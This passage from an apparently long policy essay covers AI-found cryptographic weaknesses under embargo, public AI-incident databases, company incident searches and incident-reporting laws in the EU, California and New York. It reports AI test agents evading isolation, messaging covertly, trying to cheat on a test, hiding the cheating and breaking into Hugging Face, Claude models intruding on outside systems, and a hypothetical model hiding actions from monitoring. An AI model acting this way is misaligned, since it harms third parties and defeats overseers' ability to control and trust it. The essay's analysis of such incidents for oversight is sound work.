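This is a strong reply, because a confidential copy would not help other developers unless somebody leaked it, and Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the same information. The company could fairly ask who would read the copy, how the committee would store it and whether members could quote from it. The two sides could settle those questions in an agreement much like METR's. The committee would also need help interpreting evidence that divided specialists. METR's researchers are the obvious people to ask, but they would presumably need Anthropic's permission to discuss what it had redacted.

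## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI and withheld from the public

Byrne wants Anthropic to show a parliamentary committee, in confidence, evidence that it redacted from METR's public report. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the US government similar confidential access to a discovery about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement in which the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which methods were weak or how serious the weaknesses were.

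Anthropic had published far more about two earlier discoveries: an attack in July on a proposed standard called HAWK and four papers in November on methods meant to resist quantum computers.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker before they tell the public. The two sides agree on an embargo, often 90 days, and the researchers publish the details once a fix is ready or the embargo ends. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the maker time to act and a deadline that makes the report hard to ignore. Publication then shows customers why they should update and lets other researchers check the fix.

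The practice works less well for a flaw in a mathematical method, because nobody owns the method. If a widely used method turns out to be weak, thousands of organisations have to replace it in their own systems, and the finder cannot warn them all privately. Replacement also takes years. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The most important systems have deadlines in 2030 and 2031. An embargo from December 2026 to the end of 2030 would last about sixteen times as long as the usual 90 days.

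### HAWK

HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The US standards agency, NIST, was evaluating it as a possible post-quantum standard. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview did the research in about 60 hours, at a cost Anthropic put at about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

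Coordinated disclosure suits cases like HAWK. The scheme had identifiable designers who could act on the finding, and no production system used it, so Anthropic could publish the whole attack without endangering anyone.

The attack on HAWK was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone with the code could run it against a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours and see whether it worked. Anthropic's other July result, a faster attack on a shortened version of the common cipher AES, was harder to confirm because the attack was still impractical to run. Green wrote that a computer-checked proof helps with such results, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

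### The lattice papers

Anthropic placed the November papers under a short embargo. On November 16 it shared drafts with the US government and several outside cryptographers, who later formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 people from universities and industry. Anthropic published the papers two weeks later, with computer-checked proofs.

The papers concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One describes a new attack that would require a future quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the panel published the same day, concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation against the two standards than attacks already known. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for it to succeed.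 CIRG expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

Other experts could start work at once. The next day, the security firm Trail of Bits published Ryan (2026), *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, which also found that the attack did not break the standards. On December 3, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A government without its own cryptographers could therefore compare several public opinions, all based on papers that anyone could read.

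Anthropic also reported finding no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and three of the papers strengthened the case for a slower alternative. CIRG asked AI companies to go further and publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack is much more reassuring after months of work by a leading model than after an hour.

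Even two weeks of secrecy produced rumours. Employees posted vague hints on social media and researchers said they had seen the findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), the Guardian reported on the Saturday before publication that AI companies were holding back findings that could upend the security of the entire internet. The lattice papers did not justify that description, but there was a second discovery.

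### The undisclosed weakness

On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and spies on foreign ones, told operators of the American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that discoveries by AI companies, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the danger is serious but years away, though readers had no way to tell how many years.

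Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call that night, including the internet company Cloudflare. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and advised assuming that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods that protect much of the internet (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters on December 3 that it was new and valid and affected methods in current use. He would not name the methods and said that questions about who found the weakness and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

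Two days later, the companies said in a statement that they had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public.

Much of the rest soon became public. The New York Times reported on December 7 that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, the weakness could be exploited without a quantum computer but affected only a weaker version of the method.

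If those dates are right, Anthropic already knew of a weakness in current encryption when it published the lattice papers. It said at the time that the results had no practical consequences for "today's security systems". That was true of the papers' results, but anyone who took it as general reassurance about current encryption would have been misled.

### What outsiders could check

| Disclosure | Outside expert | Smaller government | Bank |
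|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | Could run the attack on a weaker version | Could ask any competent expert to do so | Had nothing to replace |
| Lattice papers, November | Could study the proofs and estimate the attack's cost | Could read assessments by several independent experts | Could see that the advice to adopt NIST's standards still held |
| Joint statement, December | Could guess the affected method from official advice | Could rely only on American and British assurances | Could list its older methods but not judge how urgently to replace them |

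Experts had little evidence in December but drew useful inferences from it. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods but suggested that larger versions of others, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might do for the time being. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Later press reports fit his inference, but it was still a guess, because the NSA did not state in the guidance that any method had been weakened, and none of the listed methods were approved at the time for the networks it was addressing.

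A bank needs to know when an attack will be practical, as well as the name of the method. Suppose its records must stay secret for *x* years, replacing its encryption will take *y* years, and a practical attack is *z* years away. The records are safe only if *x* + *y* is no greater than *z*, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. With *x* = 7 and *y* = 4, the bank can wait four years before it starts if *z* is 15. If *z* is 5, some records will be readable up to six years too early even if it starts today. The bank can work out *x* and *y*, but the best evidence about *z* is under embargo.

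A bank can still prepare. CIRG advises organisations to design systems so that they can quickly replace one cryptographic method with another, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) gives similar advice. This is worth doing whichever method is weak, though a bank's board may find it easier to postpone the work when there is no date to meet.

### The case for the embargo

The companies have a strong reason to keep their methods secret. A working attack on encryption in current use would help criminals and hostile states immediately, while defenders would need years to replace the broken encryption. Spies could also use the attack on data they have already collected. These risks did not apply to HAWK, which was not in use, or to the lattice attack, because nobody could carry it out.

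Keeping the name of the weak method secret is harder to defend. Publishing the name would show attackers where to look, but the NSA could hardly tell people what to replace without revealing it. Valsorda had a plausible answer within about a day, and the name was in the press five days after the warning. By then secrecy offered little protection, and it had caused needless worry among people who relied on other methods. Prince, for example, had told people to assume that RSA was affected, but according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

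The value of the embargo also depends on how soon someone else finds the same weakness. If the chance of that is 30 percent a year, the probability that the weakness stays secret for four years is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. At 5 percent a year, the probability is about 81 percent. The companies said they had found the weaknesses "separately", which suggests that others could too. If OpenAI instead set out to replicate a result it had heard about, as the press account may imply, its success is weaker evidence that a rival could find the weaknesses unaided. The companies are withholding the exact dates, which would help to show which of these happened.

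### Who got the warning first

The US government received the details first, Britain received at least some of them, and Cloudflare received a briefing. Other governments may have had private warnings, but the companies mentioned warning only the US government. Countries without the details had to rely on statements from agencies in Washington and London that the threat was real when deciding how much to spend on replacing their encryption. Even Britain, which knew more, let the NSA decide what to publish.

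Some governments will hesitate to rely on the NSA, since a spy agency can exploit weaknesses that other countries have not repaired. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, recalls Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became a standard in the 2000s although it could contain a backdoor. NIST moved to drop it in 2014, after leaked documents described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography. Hinchcliffe accepts that no public evidence shows the new weaknesses are deliberate. Still, because of this history, an NSA warning that governments cannot verify may persuade fewer of them than a published proof would.

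The inequality could become permanent. Reuters has reported that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and a right to see significant discoveries first. It also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some research at the agency's request. The NSA told the New York Times that it was not slowing technology down and was working with the companies on defence. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that limits on legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but cryptographers have long trusted methods because many people tried and failed to break them. Allowing only cleared staff to try would weaken that test.

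### Rumour and markets

Investors had to guess as well, because the companies had not said whether bitcoin, whose signatures rely on elliptic curves, was affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin's price fell sharply that week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. After the joint statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Anyone who knew whether bitcoin was affected could have traded against people who did not, which is a good reason to keep the time between private briefings and a public warning short.

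Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how, with little information available, people online made increasingly dire claims, including that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The government and the companies had not said whether the discovery only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke a method completely. Saying which would have helped a finance ministry more than general reassurance, and would have revealed much less than publishing the technique behind the discovery.

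### Testing a claim without publishing the method

Outside experts could check the severity of the weakness without learning how the attack works. A panel such as CIRG could create test keys of several sizes, keep the solutions secret and ask the companies to break the keys. It would then publish which sizes they broke, how long each took and what it cost. If those results were too sensitive to publish, the panel could show them to any government that agreed to keep them confidential, including those that do not share intelligence with the United States.

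The companies could also prove that they knew of a weakness by a certain date. They could publish a digital fingerprint of their research notes, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. When they later release the notes, anyone could confirm that the notes existed on the day the fingerprint appeared. It is too late to prove what Anthropic knew in October this way, but the companies could start with their next discovery.

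The December embargo has no public end date. The companies and the US government could review it on a set schedule, perhaps every six months, and state each time whether the reasons for secrecy still hold. They should publish the weakness sooner if someone else finds it, because the embargo would then mainly keep defenders uninformed.

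## Incident records: public databases and company logs

AI companies may not know about failures of their own systems until somebody searches the logs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the encryption findings they withheld. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' computers, and in August it discovered a fourth that its search had missed. Public databases of AI incidents could not have revealed any of the four sooner, because the databases depend mostly on the press.

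### Three public databases

Anyone can submit a news article or other public account to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors decide whether it describes a new incident and record details such as who developed the AI system and who deployed it. Many incident titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors usually can't confirm what happened. The number of reports attached to an entry reflects how much coverage the incident received, not how serious it was. For example, an entry about the exposure of over 100,000 chatbot conversations has five reports, and an entry about at least 10,000 harmful chatbots has one.

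The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which instead uses software to collect news articles and AI to summarise each event. The OECD distinguishes incidents, where AI contributed to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), exists because Anthropic published a risk report and journalists wrote about it. The monitor would have had no such entry if a company had the same concerns but published nothing.

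AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. Besides incidents, it covers disputes about systems that may not have hurt anyone. It too works from public sources. It has released its entries under a Creative Commons licence, which lets people reuse them if they give credit.

The OECD has government backing, but the AIID has struggled to cover its costs. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reported that the database had over 400,000 active users in 2025, and that in November it transferred enough data to download the whole collection nearly 80,000 times. Hosting costs jumped the next month. McGregor wanted long-term funding from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, and announced a one-year trial in which a limited number of sponsors would get "early and guaranteed access to incident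 data and metadata" and direct input into the database's development.

McGregor did not say how much earlier the sponsors would see the data, or promise that any particular part would stay free. The site still offers everyone a download of the complete database. Early access would do little harm if it meant a few days, but a regulator that uses the free version should know how long the delay is. The sponsors' influence over development deserves more attention, because companies that sell protection against AI incidents benefit when there seem to be many incidents. The AIID could address this by publishing what sponsors asked for and what it changed. Publishers still hold the copyright in the news articles, even though the download is free.

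All three databases miss failures that nobody outside a company knows about. They also miss cases where victims don't realise that AI was involved or settle confidentially with the company.

### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

The expected number of entries in a public database is *N* × *r* × *d*, where *N* is the number of times people use AI, *r* is the number of incidents per use, and *d* is the share of incidents that become public. In a hypothetical example, AI systems perform one billion tasks in the first year and cause one incident per million tasks, or 1,000 in total. If a tenth of them reach the press, the database gains 100 entries. The next year the systems perform three billion tasks but cause only one incident per two million tasks, or 1,500 in total. Journalists have become more interested and report 12 percent of them, so the database gains 180 entries, 80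 percent more than in the first year, even though the incident rate has halved.

The number of documented incidents in Stanford's survey rose by 55 percent in 2025. A 55 percent increase in AI use would explain the whole rise, even if the rate of incidents per use stayed the same. A similar increase in press attention would also explain it. The count could also understate the growth in incidents if AI use grew faster than journalists' ability to report on it.

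Researchers sometimes estimate an unknown total by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 150 appear on both, the second list contains half of the first. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.5, or 400. But the method works only if the lists are compiled independently. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers will overlap heavily, which makes the estimate too low, and an incident that no newspaper can learn about can't appear in either.

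### How the Hugging Face incident became public

The best-known AI incident of 2026 became public because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. On July 16, the company, which runs a site for sharing AI models and data, announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify who was running it.

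The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. They shared information, looked for ways to cheat on the test and broke into Hugging Face as part of that effort. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

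Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the messages or what they meant. Hugging Face could not have known this, so a database built on its announcement would have recorded the attack but not the missed warning. OpenAI acknowledged the warning in its August 26 account.

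### What METR could investigate at OpenAI

The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes the terms of the work in unusual detail.

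Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. METR then traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. If METR had accepted the first set, it would have known much less and might not have realised it.

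The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The two reports are only partly independent, because METR worked from OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on METR's findings.

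METR's team could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although that model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture. An evaluator with more time, or with models from another company, could have reduced this risk.

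OpenAI could redact any non-public information that fell outside the scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text.

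### What the Senate heard

Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1. The subcommittee held its hearing on September 30, a day before the answers were due.

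Hawley said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incident instead. He could tell the senators what the agents had done, including that they had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. But METR's investigation did not cover the questions a legislator would most want to ask Altman, such as why nobody acted on the signs in May and whether the new safeguards will work.

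The accounts differed even on how many agents OpenAI launched, with about 10,000 in Liu's report of the testimony and "tens of thousands" in METR's written report. The difference hardly affects how serious the attack was, but it would change any estimate of the share of agents that took part.

Senator Andy Kim worried that many such incidents may never become public. A day before the hearing, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government must evaluate systemic failures with regulation in mind. To do that, Congress would need records from several companies, including those that have not announced an incident.

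### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents. In each, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected.

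Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search quickly, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The earliest previously known case was from April.

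Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Anthropic did not say how many milder cases there were.

Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search is thorough. A search with a 50 percent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), so the result can't rule out a search that poor at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, which makes them an easy test.

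The incident rate also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The four incidents involved seven runs, because one occurred in four runs of the same test. The first scan found six of these runs among 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. Across 481 million transcripts, the seven runs are about one in 69 million. This lower rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when a test is wrongly connected to the internet, because it includes many transcripts in which Claude had no chance to attack anyone.

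Anthropic's interpretation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly stated that its targets were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that Claude had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and it regretted making such strong claims so early. It released the transcript of the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, so outsiders can judge that case for themselves, but they can't do the same for the other incidents or check Anthropic's search for incidents.

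Members of Congress had asked Anthropic for the logs. In a letter of September 2, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company's August 24 reply neither included them nor explained which period, models and tests the first scan had covered. Casar had also asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There were others, and an explanation of the first scan's coverage might have helped an outsider notice what it left out.

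### Eleven months without a filter

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed another failure. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to give training feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

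The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flagged messages, so an absence of alerts during those eleven months would not have been evidence that no misuse occurred. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors and its own staff had written. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

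This is decent evidence against widespread abuse, but it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet failed to flag. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms. Anyone who relied on the February report had no way to discover the omission.

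An outside tip revealed another incident in the August report, in which a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic also redacted one incident in full. The company had a Claude model review the draft, and the review described this incident as among the most informative about alignment and said a less detailed version could have been published. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the amount of alarming information the company had volunteered, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the company, could test that assumption by requesting an outside review, but had not done so.

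### Threat reports

Companies also choose the cases in their threat reports, which describe people who misuse their models. Anthropic (2026) presented "some of those cases" in its September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic tries to measure how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack, so it is judging how much its own product contributed. Publishing the total number of cases in each category would show how selective the examples are without revealing how the company detects misuse.

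### Voluntary, mandatory and mixed reporting

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. In 2026, several came to its attention through events outside its normal monitoring.

| Incident | When it happened | How the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | An alert on OpenAI's systems, three days after Hugging Face's announcement |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 onwards | A review that began two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
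| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| Contractors' unauthorised use of Anthropic's models | By April 2026 | An outside tip |

Companies may report incidents faster and more candidly when reporting is voluntary and they don't fear punishment. A company would not put material like OpenAI's timeline or the Mythos 5 transcript on an official form. One company's disclosure can also prompt others to look for the same problem, as OpenAI's seems to have done at Anthropic. But voluntary reporting makes candid companies look worse than silent ones. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its filters. The rivals may have no similar gap in their filters, may not have looked for one, or may have decided not to disclose it.

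Mandatory reporting would remove much of this disadvantage, because every company would have the same duty. Several laws already require some incident reports. But a duty to report known incidents gives companies a reason not to search for them. In June 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have reported none of its four break-ins, because it didn't yet know about them. Companies therefore also need a duty to keep logs and search them. Lawmakers must also define an incident narrowly enough that regulators aren't overwhelmed by trivial reports. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer is a fairly clear threshold, while "misaligned behaviour" would leave each company to decide what counts.

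Liability complicates both approaches. At the Senate hearing, Hawley said of AI developers, "if you break it, you pay for it". The law professor Paul Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for some serious harms, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. Strict liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent such harms, but also to keep quiet about any that nobody has traced to them. Lawmakers could counter this by penalizing companies more heavily for hiding an incident than for reporting one.

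Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. American airlines must report accidents, while pilots and other staff can report near misses to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that staff report promptly. Near misses also happen with AI, and a law that covered only actual harm would exclude them. For example, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the senators about an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

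A mixed system for AI could require companies to report any break-in by their models, and protect companies that voluntarily report less serious events, such as a test mistakenly connected to the internet in which the model did nothing harmful. Removing names would work less well than in aviation, because so few companies run the most advanced models that readers could often guess which one was involved. The body that receives the reports could instead publish combined totals and a general description of each kind of failure.

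Such reports should also state how many transcripts the company searched, how it chose them and how good the search was. An outside evaluator could measure the quality of the search by hiding 100 invented incidents among the real transcripts. If the search found 90, it would probably catch between 84 and 96 percent of similar incidents, and a regulator could roughly estimate how many real incidents it had missed.

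## Reports that the law requires and who may read them

Developers of the most capable AI models already have to report serious incidents to the European Union and California, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. All three also require companies to send officials their own risk assessments. Most of these filings are confidential, so the public has to rely on documents that companies write for publication and, in the two states, on an anonymized yearly summary.

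### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of such a model, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

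The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies another way.

Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office a model report around the time it releases a new model. The report describes how the model behaves, which risks the company tested for, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

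The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

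The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

Officials must keep trade secrets and other sensitive material in these reports confidential. They may share it with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A journalist can request the reports under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation. The Act does not require a regular public summary of the incidents in these reports.

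### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow,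 and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The redaction rule gives readers much of what METR supplied in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, without requiring them to rely on an evaluator. But it covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. It would not cover what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment in November, or facts that a company never put in its report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill also sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so two companies can describe the same risk in ways that readers cannot compare.

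Other material goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

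The public cannot get any of these filings under California's public records law. The Office or the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not give similar permission to share the quarterly summaries, which the Office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. A California legislator may therefore find it easier to learn about an incident than about the company's earlier assessment of the risk.

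New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on March 27, 2026, closely follows California's SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main differences are that the RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, lets an office in the Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, and lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers. The 72 hours start when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't delay its report until it has finished investigating.

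New York also exempts the filings from its public records law. But the office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, according to the insurance reference publisher IRMI. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor lists wider access to incident reports as one of the bill's advantages over California's law. Developers pay for the office through fees, which should help it afford staff who can understand the reports.

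### An imagined incident in 2027

Suppose a large developer discovers on March 1, 2027, that one of its models has hidden its actions from the company's monitoring and broken into a supplier's network. The company sells the model in Europe, but was using it for its own programming when the break-in happened. Nobody is hurt. The company decides the same day that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, so the deception counts as a critical safety incident in both states. The company also treats the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code.

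| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | March 6 | March 16 | March 4 |
| What a legislator learns | Nothing automatically, but can question the Commission | The report, if officials pass it on; otherwise a summary around January 2028 | The report, if officials share it; otherwise a summary from January 2028 |
| What a journalist learns | Whatever the Commission agrees to release | The yearly summary | The yearly summary |
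| What another regulator learns | The report, if it has a confidentiality arrangement | The report, if it is a federal or appropriate state agency and officials pass it on | The report, if officials share it |

California's first summary is due from January 1, 2027, too early to include this incident. The next would come about ten months after the discovery. By then, AI would be able to complete tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long, if that length still doubled every four to seven months, as in the study that the United Nations panel cites.

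Both states must publish only anonymised and combined information in these summaries. A reader might learn that a model deceived its developer during internal use, but not which company or model was involved. Because so few companies are large enough for the rules to apply, officials may also have to leave out such details of the incident to keep the company anonymous.

British regulators would have to ask for the report. New York's law would let its office share it with them, while California's list of permitted recipients does not mention foreign governments. The AI Office could share it if Britain had the necessary confidentiality arrangement with the EU.

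The supplier could tell the public much sooner, since these laws don't stop a victim from disclosing a break-in. Journalists would probably learn of it that way, as they did when Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems in July 2026. If the supplier never noticed the break-in, the public might hear nothing for ten months.

If the company itself decided that the deception had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, it would not have to report the incident to either state.

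### Which of the 2026 break-ins had to be reported

California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
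- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
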